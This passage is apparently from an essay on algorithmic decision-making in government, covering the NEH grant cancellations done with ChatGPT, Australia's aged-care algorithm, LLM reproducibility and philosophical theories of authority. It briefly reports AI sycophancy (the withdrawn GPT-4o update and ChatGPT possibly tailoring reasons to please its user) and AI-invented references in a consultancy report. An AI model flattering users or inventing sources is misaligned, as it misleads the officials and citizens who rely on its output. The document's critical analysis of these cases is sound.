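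One of Anderson's ten recommendations was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only noted this recommendation and pointed to its planned escalation route for complex cases. In its defence, it cited the 2023 trial and the later assessments, which had informed changes to the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

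A month later, a Senate committee went further and recommended in its interim report that clinicians be able to override the algorithms. Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) covered the report on 26 November. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* says this was one of 19 recommendations and that the committee wanted the law to let a human intervene during the assessment, without waiting for an appeal. Labor's senators reserved their comments for the final report, and the committee extended its inquiry to November 2027.

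The government expects its review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent review of how the system sets funding and priority should follow in the first half of that year. The government has also set aside A$18.1 million to review and refine the algorithm, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*.

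### Whether assessors would decide better

Anderson's investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or how often they were wrong. Orange City Life reports him as saying that many of the outcomes were inappropriate, but this is a judgement about contested cases, not an error rate. His findings on law, transparency and auditing are serious and would hold even if the algorithm were very accurate, but they don't establish that assessors with a power to override it would make fewer mistakes.

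The evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Assessors meet the person, sometimes for up to three hours, and learn things that the algorithm ignores. Overrides are most likely to help in that situation. But about 24 per cent of assessments take place over the phone, and results varied widely under the old system, when assessors had more discretion. A ban on overrides may not remove all discretion. An assessor who thinks the result will be too low can skew her answers to the questionnaire, and nobody could count this as an override.

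The department could find out fairly cheaply. Before the algorithm runs, each assessor would record the level she thinks the person needs. Independent clinicians would judge the right level for a random sample of cases, without knowing which answer came from the algorithm and which from the assessor. Later records of falls, hospital admissions and moves into residential care would provide a further check. The department would then know how many of the assessors' changes would have been corrections, how large the remaining errors were, and whether the changes worked better for some conditions, such as motor neurone disease, than for others.

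The January 2027 route won't provide this evidence by itself, because it will collect only the cases that delegates choose to escalate. It could still reveal particular faults. If delegates keep escalating cases that involve the same illness, the designers can change the rule for everyone who has it, including people whose assessors never complained.

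## Fact-finding and replicable research before a decision

The power to override an algorithm does little good unless somebody has collected the facts that show its output is wrong. Most of those facts come from two procedures.

Fact-finding establishes what is true in a particular case. An official hears from the people the decision will affect, questions them, checks their testimony against other evidence, and looks for what is missing from the file. Replicable research supports more general claims, using methods and data open enough that others can repeat the work and compare results.

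A ministry deciding whether to end a fishing town's fuel subsidy could use both a hearing and a study. At the hearing, it might learn that the owners of a third of the boats have already agreed to sell them to another port, which the study would miss because no dataset records the sale yet. The study could show what happened to other ports that lost a subsidy, which the hearing would not cover.

Repeating research matters because experts make mistakes that readers can't see in the finished paper. In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90 per cent of GDP had shrunk by 0.1 per cent a year on average. Politicians cited the paper to argue for spending cuts. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, couldn't reproduce the figure until Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their spreadsheet. He and two colleagues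 then found that a formula had left out five countries, and they disputed other choices about data and weighting. They estimated that these economies had grown by 2.2 per cent a year on average.

The argument that a machine's answer replaces neither procedure goes like this:

- A decision about a person, a grant or an industry should rest on facts that someone has checked.
- For the facts of a case, checking means hearing the people affected. For general claims, it means letting others repeat the work.
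- A general AI model produces its answer without hearing anyone, and others can't repeat it.
- Therefore its answer can't take the place of either procedure, however plausible it looks.

The first premise is too strong. A council shouldn't hold a hearing over a £50 parking refund. Checking is worth doing when the chance that it will prevent a wrong decision, multiplied by the loss from that decision, is greater than the cost of checking. The argument still applies to many of the disputed decisions, because they often involve someone's livelihood.

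The third premise is true of only some uses of AI. AI voice agents already interview job applicants, so software can collect testimony. But a chatbot that answers from a two-line description of a project has no testimony, and whether others can reproduce its answer depends on how the office uses the chatbot.

### What makes a model's answer hard to repeat

A prompt's wording can change a model's answer. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested two OpenAI models on 198 graduate-level science questions, asking each question 100 times with each version of the prompt. Polite and commanding prompts led to similar overall scores, but on individual questions the wording could make a large difference in either direction. An office that uses a model to decide claims could miss this if it checked only the average, and a claimant's result could depend on whether the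 prompt included "please". The office can address this by publishing the exact prompt, running several wordings fixed in advance, and referring every case where the answers differ to a person.

The same prompt can also produce different answers on different runs. Models normally pick each word partly at random, and setting the "temperature" to zero is supposed to stop this. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab tested this by asking an open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, or word fragments. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

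The answers differed because a server handles several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds numbers, which affects the rounding. When the researchers rewrote the calculations to remove this dependence, all 1,000 answers matched, though the model ran more slowly. An office that rents a commercial chatbot usually can't rewrite its calculations, but it can run each case many times and report how the answers split. If a model answers "yes" to a borderline application in 60 per cent of runs, two runs will disagree 48 per cent of the time, and the applicant should know how close her case was.

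Companies also change their models. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become too flattering and agreeable, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). If an official used ChatGPT for an assessment that weekend, nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat it. An office can avoid this problem by using a dated version for as long as the supplier offers it, or by keeping its own copy of an open model. It should also rerun a fixed set of test cases whenever the model changes.

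People may not know what a chatbot's answer was based on, because the chatbot can't list the training texts behind a claim and the web pages it consults may change within a week. An office can restrict it to a stored set of documents, require a quoted passage for every factual claim, and check automatically that the passage exists. The check will catch an invented source but not an important one that the search missed, so the office also needs to keep the search terms.

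With all these fixes, a model's answer would be easier to repeat than most human judgements. Published research by people is often hard to replicate too. In *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), 36 per cent of 100 repeated psychology studies gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97 per cent of the originals. A repeatable answer can still be wrong, as Robodebt's averages were.

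### How officials cancelled the humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is the US federal agency that funds work in the humanities, including that of historians, museums and archives. In early April 2025, officials cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Colleen McMahon, the federal judge who heard the resulting lawsuits, gives the fullest account in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026).

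The NEH normally awards grants slowly. Panels of experts review the applications, staff add recommendations, and a council that includes 26 private citizens advises the chair, who makes the final decision. Chairs had followed the council's advice more than 90 per cent of the time. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for about two decades, could remember only a couple of cancelled grants, which involved people who had broken the terms.

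In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) then did the first round of sorting themselves, rating each grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable for its connection to these subjects. Michael McDonald, who became acting chair in March, testified that the purpose was to identify grants for possible termination.

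On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the president's office, met the agency's leaders. Both men were in their twenties and had no experience of government, grant-making or judging humanities research. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The next day Wolfson sent them the staff ratings.

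Fox then used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated "not applicable". Court exhibits listed by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026), one of the plaintiffs, show that he submitted 1,162 descriptions with a standard prompt that began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a factual answer of less than 120 characters, starting with yes or no and followed by a brief explanation. He also told ChatGPT not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description".

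Fox did not define DEI in the prompt, and he admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. The words "relate at all" meant that almost any connection to DEI would count. Setting the threshold that low was a value judgment, although the question looked factual. ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and for a scholarly edition of ancient Roman laws, which it said "contributes to understanding Roman history and law".

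It also answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry lobbied American cities to change their building codes. The answer was 178 characters long and included the words "This description". Unless Fox used a different version of the prompt for that grant, both the length and the wording broke his instructions, and anyone checking the answers could have noticed.

Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox looked at the short description in the spreadsheet, the size of the grant and how much money was left. They didn't open the applications, the projects' websites or the material NEH staff had produced when they first reviewed the applications, so the expert reviews the agency had already paid for played no part.

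Fox merged ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings. According to ACLS, he marked every grant that staff had flagged as involving DEI, so a "low" rating counted the same as a "high" one. The exhibit notes in the American Historical Association's *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit* (2026) add that he labelled these grants "NEH identified DEI involvement". This label presented even a staff member's cautious rating as the agency's finding.

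McDonald received the list but did not know that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons. On 1 April he emailed Fox that a grant should continue if the stated reason showed no DEI component, but conceded that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh later testified that he and Fox had rejected the recommendation. DOGE staff wrote the termination letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom with his permission, and sent them from an address outside the agency.

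About 1,477 grants were on the cancellation lists, and only about 40 awarded under President Biden survived. McMahon counts 1,057 that lost their funding because of the DEI label alone. Most of the others, roughly 400, had no such label and lost their funding because the previous administration had awarded them, so a more accurate model would not have saved them.

### What it would have cost to check

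The cancelled grants were worth about $70,000 each on average. For $200 a grant, a reviewer paid $100 an hour could have spent two hours reading the application and telephoning the grantee. If cancelling a grant by mistake wastes about as much as the grant is worth, that $200 was worth spending as long as it had more than a 0.3 per cent chance of preventing a mistake. Reviewing every grant this way would have taken about 2,800 hours, or three and a half weeks for 20 people, which is within the 30 days allowed by the president's order on reviewing grants.

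A telephone call would also have turned up facts that project descriptions don't contain. Elizabeth Kadetsky, who had a $60,000 grant for a book about a temple theft, alleged that the NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her university job. Benjamin Holtzman alleged that his grant barred him from teaching, which left him without other income. The termination letters said that "exceptional circumstances" had made the usual notification impossible.

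### The ruling

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the grantees on three grounds:

- The cancellations violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because officials had penalised grantees for viewpoints they associated with DEI and for a perceived link to the Biden administration.
- They violated the guarantee of equal protection in the Fifth Amendment, because officials had classified projects by race, ethnicity, religion, sex and similar traits.
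- They were *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the officials' legal powers, because Congress had given authority over the grants to the NEH's chair and none to DOGE.

The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", and compared the excuse to that of a lawyer who blames AI for fictitious cases in a brief. She permanently barred the government from giving effect to the cancellations, though her order doesn't require it to pay the money immediately. The agency has begun restoring the grants, according to the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026). The Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* reports that the equal protection question is now before the Second Circuit,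 the federal appeals court for the region.

McMahon ruled that cancelling grants for their viewpoint violated the First Amendment, and wrote that the accuracy of the DEI labels did not matter to that question. The cancellations would still have been unconstitutional if a panel of professors had read every application and labelled each one perfectly. She criticised the lack of any meaningful review, but did not rule that officials must check what a chatbot tells them. The plaintiffs also argued that cancelling grants in bulk without considering each one was arbitrary, a claim that bears directly on fact-finding. She left it undecided because recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on whether her court could hear it.

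She also suggested that ChatGPT might have given reasons just to satisfy what Fox seemed to want. This is plausible, but the answers alone can't establish it, because a standard as broad as "relate at all" could produce many of the same results. Someone could test the idea by asking the question in reverse or by including projects that experts agree have nothing to do with DEI.

The fact-finding that officials had skipped took place during the lawsuit. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record, and none of them mentioned AI. After the judge ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more, and the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned the main participants under oath. In the *Video-Recorded Deposition of Justin Fox* (2026), Fox said that messages he had exchanged with DOGE colleagues on his personal phone had been deleted automatically, though he maintained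 that he had never used that phone for NEH business. ChatGPT's role is unusually well documented because Fox kept the prompt and the answers in a spreadsheet.

### Human authority without fact-finding

ChatGPT could not cancel a grant, and Fox or Cavanaugh could have rejected any of its answers. The government failed to identify a single case in which Fox had disagreed with one of ChatGPT's reasons and kept the grant. A rule that a human must make the final decision would have changed nothing, because people had the final say throughout.

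McDonald, who had the legal authority, objected to some of the cancellations and would probably have saved some grants. A defender of human judgement could therefore reply that the wrong humans decided. That is a fair point about who should hold authority, but it doesn't show that McDonald would have found the facts. In his email he relied on the reasons in the spreadsheet, and he testified that the aim was "a clean slate". A more useful rule, applied equally to people and programs, would have forbidden cancelling a grant before reading the application and hearing from the grantee.

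I think it's mostly right to say that the case has little to do with AI, since Fox had started with keyword searches and could have finished with them. But ChatGPT added a reason for each grant, written in seconds. Unlike a list of search hits, a column headed "DEI Rationale" looks as if somebody has considered every project.

### AI systems that do the research

Other AI systems do the checking themselves, some of them very well. In medicine, the standard way to summarise evidence is a systematic review. Researchers search for every study on a question, screen the studies against fixed criteria, then extract and combine the results, which often takes more than a year. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduces otto-SR, which uses language models for the screening and extraction.

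Otto-SR correctly kept 96.7 per cent of the eligible studies, compared with 81.7 per cent for the usual two human reviewers, and it was about as good at excluding ineligible ones. It extracted data with 93.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 79.7 per cent for people. The researchers then used it to repeat and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous reviews, and finished in two days what they estimated would take people about 12 work-years. In the median review, it found two eligible studies that the original reviewers had probably missed. With the updated data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and another lost one.

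This is a serious counterexample to the claim that a machine's answer can't replace replicable research. The system follows written criteria and makes a separate decision about each study, so an outsider can check and dispute any of them. People had already framed the question and written the criteria, and the evidence consisted of published studies, which are advantages a ministry often lacks. A literature review would not reveal that the boats are about to leave, but a ministry that gets its review in days has more time to learn such things at the harbour.

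AI agents can also rerun other people's analyses. Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) created *CORE-Bench*, a test based on 90 published papers in computer science, social science and medicine. An agent receives a paper's code and data, has to get the code working, and answers questions about the results. The best agent in 2024 completed 21 per cent of the tasks at the hardest level. Claude Opus 4.5 later scored 95 per cent after Kapoor corrected errors in the grading, and by December 2025 he considered the test solved.

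Rerunning the code shows that it produces the published numbers, but not that the analysis was sensible. An agent that reran Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet would have got the same −0.1 per cent. To find the error, Herndon had to ask why some countries were missing. *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility in Quantitative Social Science*, a 2025 experiment led by the economist Abel Brodeur, found that teams working without AI caught more major errors in published papers than teams with AI help, which in turn caught more than teams that let the AI lead. The AI models were much weaker than today's, so the gap may have closed, but the experiment shows why success at rerunning code shouldn't count as success at finding mistakes.

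### Invented references in an official report

A report can also look like research without containing any. Australia's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The department published the report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that didn't exist. The Associated Press reported that October that it also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment in a Robodebt case.

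Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The corrected version listed 127 references instead of 141 and disclosed that the firm had used a GPT-4o system. The department said the review's substance and recommendations had not changed. The recommendations may have rested on other evidence, such as Deloitte's examination of the system under review. It is also possible that the references never supported them, in which case readers had no way to check the recommendations even before anyone found the errors.

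Rudge could catch the invented references because anyone can look up a reference, and a department could automate that check cheaply. An invented summary of an interview would be much harder to catch, because only the people in the room know what was said. Reports that rely on testimony therefore need recordings or signed notes more than longer bibliographies.

### Judging which research is good

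Even with a complete and accurate set of studies, someone must still judge which research deserves trust or money, and the evidence that AI can do this is weaker. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested this judgement on 92 pairs of research proposals on AI safety. The best model chose the proposal that experts preferred 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans and 50 per cent for random guessing. With so few pairs, chance alone can easily move a score by ten percentage points, so the model's result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

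Newer models did no better. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two scored near chance and one scored below it. A funder that had routinely upgraded its model would have received different but probably no better advice about the same proposals.

The right answers in this test are experts' opinions rather than a record of which projects succeeded. A model that disagreed with the experts could in principle be a better judge, but nobody will know until someone funds some of the proposals the experts rejected and tracks the results.

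## Whether better judgement confers the right to decide

Suppose a funder backed the AI safety proposals that the experts rejected, followed them for ten years, and found that the model had picked the better projects. The funder would then have a good reason to take the model's advice, but it is less obvious that anyone would have a duty to obey the model or whoever runs it. A nutritionist may know what her neighbour should eat, but that does not give her the right to decide his meals.

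Critics of automated decision systems often say that these systems lack legitimacy. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that they mostly do so without engaging with what political philosophers have written about legitimacy. The philosophers Joseph Raz and David Estlund both asked when knowing better gives one person authority over another, and reached different answers.

### Raz's service conception

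Authority, in Raz's *The Problem of Authority* (2006), is a right to rule. When a legitimate authority tells someone to do something, she has a duty to do it, which is more than a reason to take the instruction into account. Raz asks how one person's say-so could have that effect on another. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority is legitimate when it helps people do what they already had reason to do. Two conditions have to hold:

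- The normal justification thesis: a person would act more in line with the reasons that already apply to her if she tried to follow the authority's directives than if she didn't.
- The independence condition: on the matter in question, acting in line with those reasons is more important than deciding for herself.

Laws on the sale of medicines usually meet both conditions. Experts know better than a patient which drugs are dangerous, and she is safer if other people obey the law too. If the law served drug companies' interests instead of patients', it would fail the first condition and might have no authority over her. But she may well need to decide for herself whether to take a medicine that the law allows.

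A directive also has to replace a person's own weighing of the reasons. Suppose an official would be right 70 per cent of the time on her own and 85 per cent of the time if she followed a formula. If she follows it only when she agrees, she will do what she would have done anyway and stay at 70 per cent. Raz therefore holds that someone subject to a legitimate directive should not act on the opposing reasons that the authority was supposed to consider. The directive binds her even when it is mistaken, though she can still criticise it and campaign to change it.

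An algorithm doesn't intend to impose duties on anyone, so any claim to authority belongs to the court or ministry that turns its output into an order. Raz's argument still seems to be a good one for obeying accurate algorithms, and he compares following an authority to relying on alarm clocks and speed limiters.

That court or ministry must also have weighed the right things. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) sets out this requirement in Raz's theory, the dependence condition, which says that directives must come from the authority's own attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to the people it directs. The US hospital algorithm would fail this test because it weighed patients' expected costs when the relevant reason was how ill they were.

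### A career and a town's industry

A hypothetical employment service uses a model to recommend careers. Five years later, 80 per cent of the people who followed its advice are satisfied, compared with 60 per cent of similar people who chose for themselves. If the normal justification thesis were the only condition, the government would have a case for assigning careers.

The independence condition blocks this, and Raz's example is marriage. In a culture where spouses choose each other, nobody can enter that kind of marriage by having a parent or an official choose for them. A career is partly similar, since some of its value comes from a person taking it up as her own. Kirby traces the condition to Raz's view that autonomous people partly create what is valuable for them through the projects and relationships they commit to. Someone who commits herself to restoring violins acquires reasons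 she didn't have before, so no model could have found those reasons in her earlier records.

Raz adds that people need practice at deciding, which is why parents let children make choices that the parents would make better. He also thinks we are not fully ourselves if agents, automata or superiors make too many of our decisions. This worry is about how many decisions are made for us, so a model that only picks someone's route to work does no harm, but one that also picks her job, her flat and her friends might, even if every choice is a good one.

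The 80 per cent figure also might not hold if the advice were compulsory. It comes from people who were free to ignore the advice, and people ordered into the same jobs could be much less satisfied with them.

She can still take the advice. If she checks the model's record and then follows its recommendation, she has used her own judgement about what to trust. Independence also doesn't protect every decision about careers. The state can have the authority to close some careers to her without having the authority to assign her one. For example, an aviation regulator can refuse a licence to a would-be pilot with poor eyesight, because the passengers' lives matter more than her choosing for herself.

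The independence condition seems to protect less when a town chooses its industry than when a person chooses a career. If a fishing town has to decide whether to keep its harbour for the fleet or rebuild it for crews who maintain offshore wind turbines, no resident can make that decision for herself. Somebody else's decision will replace hers, whether it comes from the council, a majority or an algorithm. Raz also regards the need to coordinate as a standard reason for authority. Somebody has to take charge of the rescue at the scene of an accident, and he thinks politics is full of less dramatic cases like it.

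Residents would still need a way to know that the algorithm was better. Raz argues that an authority can't do its job unless people can form reliable beliefs about whether it is legitimate. If an inquiry that was reasonable given the stakes wouldn't reveal this, he says, it has no authority. Courts decide enough bail cases in a year for researchers to compare judges with a formula, but towns seldom choose an industry. Suppose an algorithm chose well for 80 per cent of towns, when only 60 per cent chose well for themselves. To have a four in five chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 80 towns that followed the algorithm and 80 that chose for themselves. They would also have to wait perhaps twenty years to see how the towns fared, and the designers would have replaced the algorithm several times by then.

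Some philosophers think Raz's theory has a more basic problem with collective decisions. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis doesn't capture when a democracy's authority is legitimate. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, likewise argues that democratic decisions don't get all their authority from being sound. If a town's vote binds residents partly because each had an equal say, that reason still holds when an algorithm has a better record.

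Raz could reply that deciding together is valuable in itself, since he accepts that some activities are. But the reply then depends on how valuable deciding together is, which his two conditions don't determine. He concedes that the independence condition only frames the problem, and that there may be no fact about whether it matters more to get the decision right or to make it oneself. Where there is no such fact, it is indeterminate whether a person is subject to the authority.

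### Estlund on experts and bosses

Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) grants the champions of expertise much of what they want. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others by standards that don't depend on how people reached them, and that some citizens know more about which ones are better. He denies that those citizens should therefore rule. Political theorists call rule by the knowledgeable epistocracy, and John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), lays out the argument for it like this:

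1. There are outcomes, independent of any procedure, by which we ought to judge the legitimacy of public decision procedures.
2. In any society, some people have better knowledge of those outcomes.
3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have sole or predominant authority.
4. Therefore, decision procedures are more likely to be legitimate if authority is concentrated in that group.

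Estlund rejects the third step, the move from "she knows best" to "she should be in charge", which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. His reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" *The Role of Authority*, an essay critical of Raz, makes the related point that being able to play the role of an authority isn't enough to be one.

If knowledge doesn't confer authority, something else must. Estlund proposes that nobody may impose decisions on others without a justification that is acceptable from every qualified point of view. A view can be mistaken and still qualify, but not if it is crazy or vicious, so a racist's objection to equal voting rights doesn't count.

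Suppose someone proposes giving university graduates extra votes. A carpenter can accept that graduates know more economics and still suspect that they share some bias, perhaps one of class, that does more damage than their knowledge does good. Perhaps nobody has measured this bias, and it may not exist. But the suspicion is neither crazy nor vicious, so the justification for extra votes fails, even if graduates do decide better.

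Majority rule also imposes decisions on people who disagree with them. Estlund answers that giving everyone an equal vote doesn't require anyone to accept that their neighbours are wiser than they are, whereas giving some people more power does. He thinks democracy must also tend to make better decisions than chance, since a coin toss would treat everyone equally too. Knowledge matters in his account, but having more of it doesn't give anyone the right to rule.

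The weak point in Estlund's theory is the word "qualified". If only people who respond properly to evidence count, an expert with good evidence could disqualify everyone who objects, but if nearly everyone counts, it is hard to see how any government could satisfy the requirement. Much of the dispute about the theory is over who counts as qualified, and people who disagree about that may never agree on whether an expert may rule.

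His objection also changes somewhat when the expert is an algorithm. A deckhand who must obey an algorithm doesn't have to accept that the graduate next door is his superior. His suspicions may also be easier to settle, since auditors can test a formula more thoroughly than they can test a class of voters. But people still choose the algorithm's goals and how it weighs one loss against another. The deckhand can suspect those people of bias, as the carpenter suspected the graduates, and no test will prove him wrong about how the losses should be weighed.

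*Automatic Authorities* (2024) makes a similar distinction. People with power must use it for the right ends and in the right way, and they must also be the right people to use it. For example, a democracy's public health authorities should decide questions of public health, even if an outsider would weigh the competing values correctly.

### Danaher's extension to algorithms

Danaher turns Estlund's argument against what he calls algocracy. He doesn't mean that machines seize power. An algocracy is a system of government in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so structure and limit what people in the system can do. One common worry about such systems is that they gather data covertly, which is a matter of privacy. Danaher is concerned with opacity instead, and his argument has two premises:

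- Legitimate decision procedures must allow people to participate in them and to understand them.
- Growing reliance on algocratic systems limits people's participation and understanding.
- Therefore, reliance on such systems threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

He supports the premise about legitimacy with Estlund's requirement, arguing that people can't accept a justification they can't follow. He rejects the view that only results count, because it could permit cruelty to witnesses whenever cruelty made verdicts more accurate. Caring only about procedure seems just as odd to him, because a respectful process can still lead to disaster. He therefore judges procedures both by their results and by how they treat people.

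Danaher says that a taxpayer facing an audit must be able to examine and challenge the factors that make the algorithm work, though she needn't follow every detail. In his view, she is not treated as an equal if she knows only that the algorithm picks out likely evaders, and not how.

Danaher illustrates the premise about algorithms with Amazon's warehouses, where software puts each item wherever there is space, so very different products sit side by side. The workers understand the purpose of the arrangement but can't find anything without the software. Danaher fears that public offices could end up in the same position through small steps that each looked like an improvement.

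Designers could in principle build systems that people can follow, but he sees several obstacles. The law protects company and government secrets. Machine learning often produces models whose makers can't explain a particular output. New programs are also added to old ones, as Weizenbaum complained in 1972, until the whole system would take an enormous amount of work to understand. If a few specialists did understand it, everyone else would have to trust them, which would turn algocracy into epistocracy.

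The second premise is true of only some algorithms. Residents can check a funder's points table more easily than an official's private reasoning, and they could help write the table. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* points out that many systems use fairly simple models, such as decision trees, and that there are promising ways to explain individual outputs of complex ones. A chatbot will also give reasons in plain English for anything it recommends, but those reasons may not be what produced the recommendation.

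### Resistance and accommodation

If algocracy threatens legitimacy, people could refuse to use algocratic systems. Danaher doubts that this is practical, since the technology that feeds them is part of ordinary life and people barely notice it. He also doubts that it would be right. An understaffed tax office, for example, can use an algorithm to find evaders whose taxes would pay for public services. Algorithms might also be fairer than officials. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky, whom Danaher discusses, argues that automation protects minorities from officials' hidden biases. Zarsky suggests that some privileged people dislike automation because they expect human officials to favour them. Danaher doesn't endorse this argument, because designers can build their own biases into a system, but he thinks it shows that refusal has a moral drawback.

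The alternative is to keep the algorithms and find some way for people to take part. Danaher considers four ways and finds problems with each:

- Human review fails when nobody can interpret the system. When experts can, it puts the public in their hands.
- Drugs or implants might improve people's reasoning, as Danaher had himself proposed in 2013. Modest improvements wouldn't enable anyone to follow a process that draws on billions of data points.
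- Citizens could use cameras and other devices to watch officials. A recording shows what an official did but doesn't explain the algorithm behind it.
- Each person could have an AI assistant, or even merge with one. Assistants would depend on companies with far more data than their users, and a user might come to follow the assistant as blindly as she would have followed the state.

His evidence for the last worry came from chess, where teams of people and computers then played the best games, and top players could be poor team members because they second-guessed the machine too often. He puts most hope in combining legal rights to review with some form of enhancement, but he isn't confident the enhancement will arrive in time.

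Since he wrote, chess programs have become so strong that a human partner adds little, which fits his pessimism. But personal AI assistants are now common, whereas he expected that individuals would find it hard to get them on useful terms. An older Australian who doesn't understand her home care assessment can ask a chatbot to explain the published rules line by line. But it can't explain equations that the department hasn't published. In cases like hers, a law requiring publication would help more than any improvement in her reasoning.

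### Whether opacity is the real problem

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that Danaher's account is too simple. Opacity can make government illegitimate, but only because it means that those in power violate their duties to the public or the public's rights. Algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense. The standards we use for human rulers therefore apply less strongly to them, and critics of algocracy need a different argument.

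A decision can be legitimate even when the reasons for it are hidden. In a secret ballot, nobody can find out why each voter chose as she did, and few people think this makes the election illegitimate. Voters don't owe each other an explanation, but a minister who cancels a grant owes one to the people affected, and she wrongs them if she hides her reasons.

Volkov's claim about algorithms' duties weakens Danaher's argument less than it first appears to. Even if an algorithm has no duties to anyone, the ministry that adopts it does, and it keeps them when it delegates the work. Australia's Ombudsman, for example, criticised a department rather than the questionnaire it used. Volkov's point would be stronger against a system for which no one was responsible, but no government yet runs on one.

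*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) gives another reason to keep asking for explanations. Showing that a decision was justified tells people that it was a good decision, but not how those in power reached it or whether they had the authority to make it. The paper also considers the objection that accuracy matters more than explanation when the stakes are high, and replies that illegitimate power is unlikely to be used wisely for long. That is plausible as a generalisation about governments, but a defender of a particular algorithm could show that the prediction was wrong in that case.

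Ferreira raises a different challenge in *Inscrutable processes*. He thinks people constantly follow guidance they can't reproduce. Patients do this with doctors, and courts sometimes adopt another court's conclusion without examining its reasoning because they don't feel competent to judge the matter. Ferreira calls this a division of deliberative labour, and like other divisions of labour it lets a group achieve more than its members could separately.

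Ferreira distinguishes knowing conformity, in which a person understands why the guidance is right, from mere conformity, in which she knows only what the guidance is. A child who avoids a hot stove because her parents told her to is a mere conformer, but she escapes being burnt just as surely as a child who understands heat. Ferreira concludes that guidance from an algorithm isn't inappropriate merely because nobody can follow its workings. He grants that a patient could in principle ask her doctor for reasons, while nobody can have such an exchange with the most complex algorithms. But he sees this as one end of a spectrum that also includes decisions made behind closed doors.

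The argument works well as a defence of trust. Ferreira openly assumes that the process succeeds and that its aims are worthwhile, and he thinks we can judge an inscrutable process only by its outcomes. Outcomes are easy to judge with stoves, but harder when a town chooses its industry, because there is only one outcome, it is decades away, and residents disagree about what would count as success.

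Understanding is also useful when circumstances change. A child who understands heat will keep away from a campfire, but one who has only learned to avoid the stove may not. Likewise, an official who just follows a model will have trouble noticing when it no longer fits the town.

Ferreira's argument also concerns whether a person may reasonably follow guidance, and it doesn't establish that anyone may force them to follow it. The patient can refuse the operation. When a doctor's advice becomes compulsory, as in a quarantine, a public body with legal powers gives the order and has to answer for it. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that deference leaves citizens obeying laws they can't endorse as their own. Her objection applies much more to the quarantine than to the operation.

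### Judging procedures by results

A pure instrumentalist would say that a procedure is legitimate solely because of the results it produces. On this view, participation and explanation don't matter in themselves, and if an algorithm produces better results than a council, the algorithm should decide. Danaher wasn't sure that anyone held this view, but Richard Arneson had defended it in 2003 in *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy*.

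Instrumentalists have a good answer to Estlund's question about what makes the expert boss. Every procedure gives somebody power over others, and the people harmed by a worse procedure never agreed to it either. If a bail algorithm would prevent more crime than judges do, anyone who keeps judges in charge for the sake of procedure owes the additional victims an explanation. In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan compares voters to a jury. A defendant has a right to competent jurors, and few people would say the jurors' wish to take part outweighs it.

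This argument is very persuasive for bail and juries, where the people deciding put someone else at risk if they are wrong. It is less persuasive for a town choosing its own industry, because the residents will suffer most of the consequences of a bad choice. People ordinarily have more right to take risks with their own lives than with other people's.

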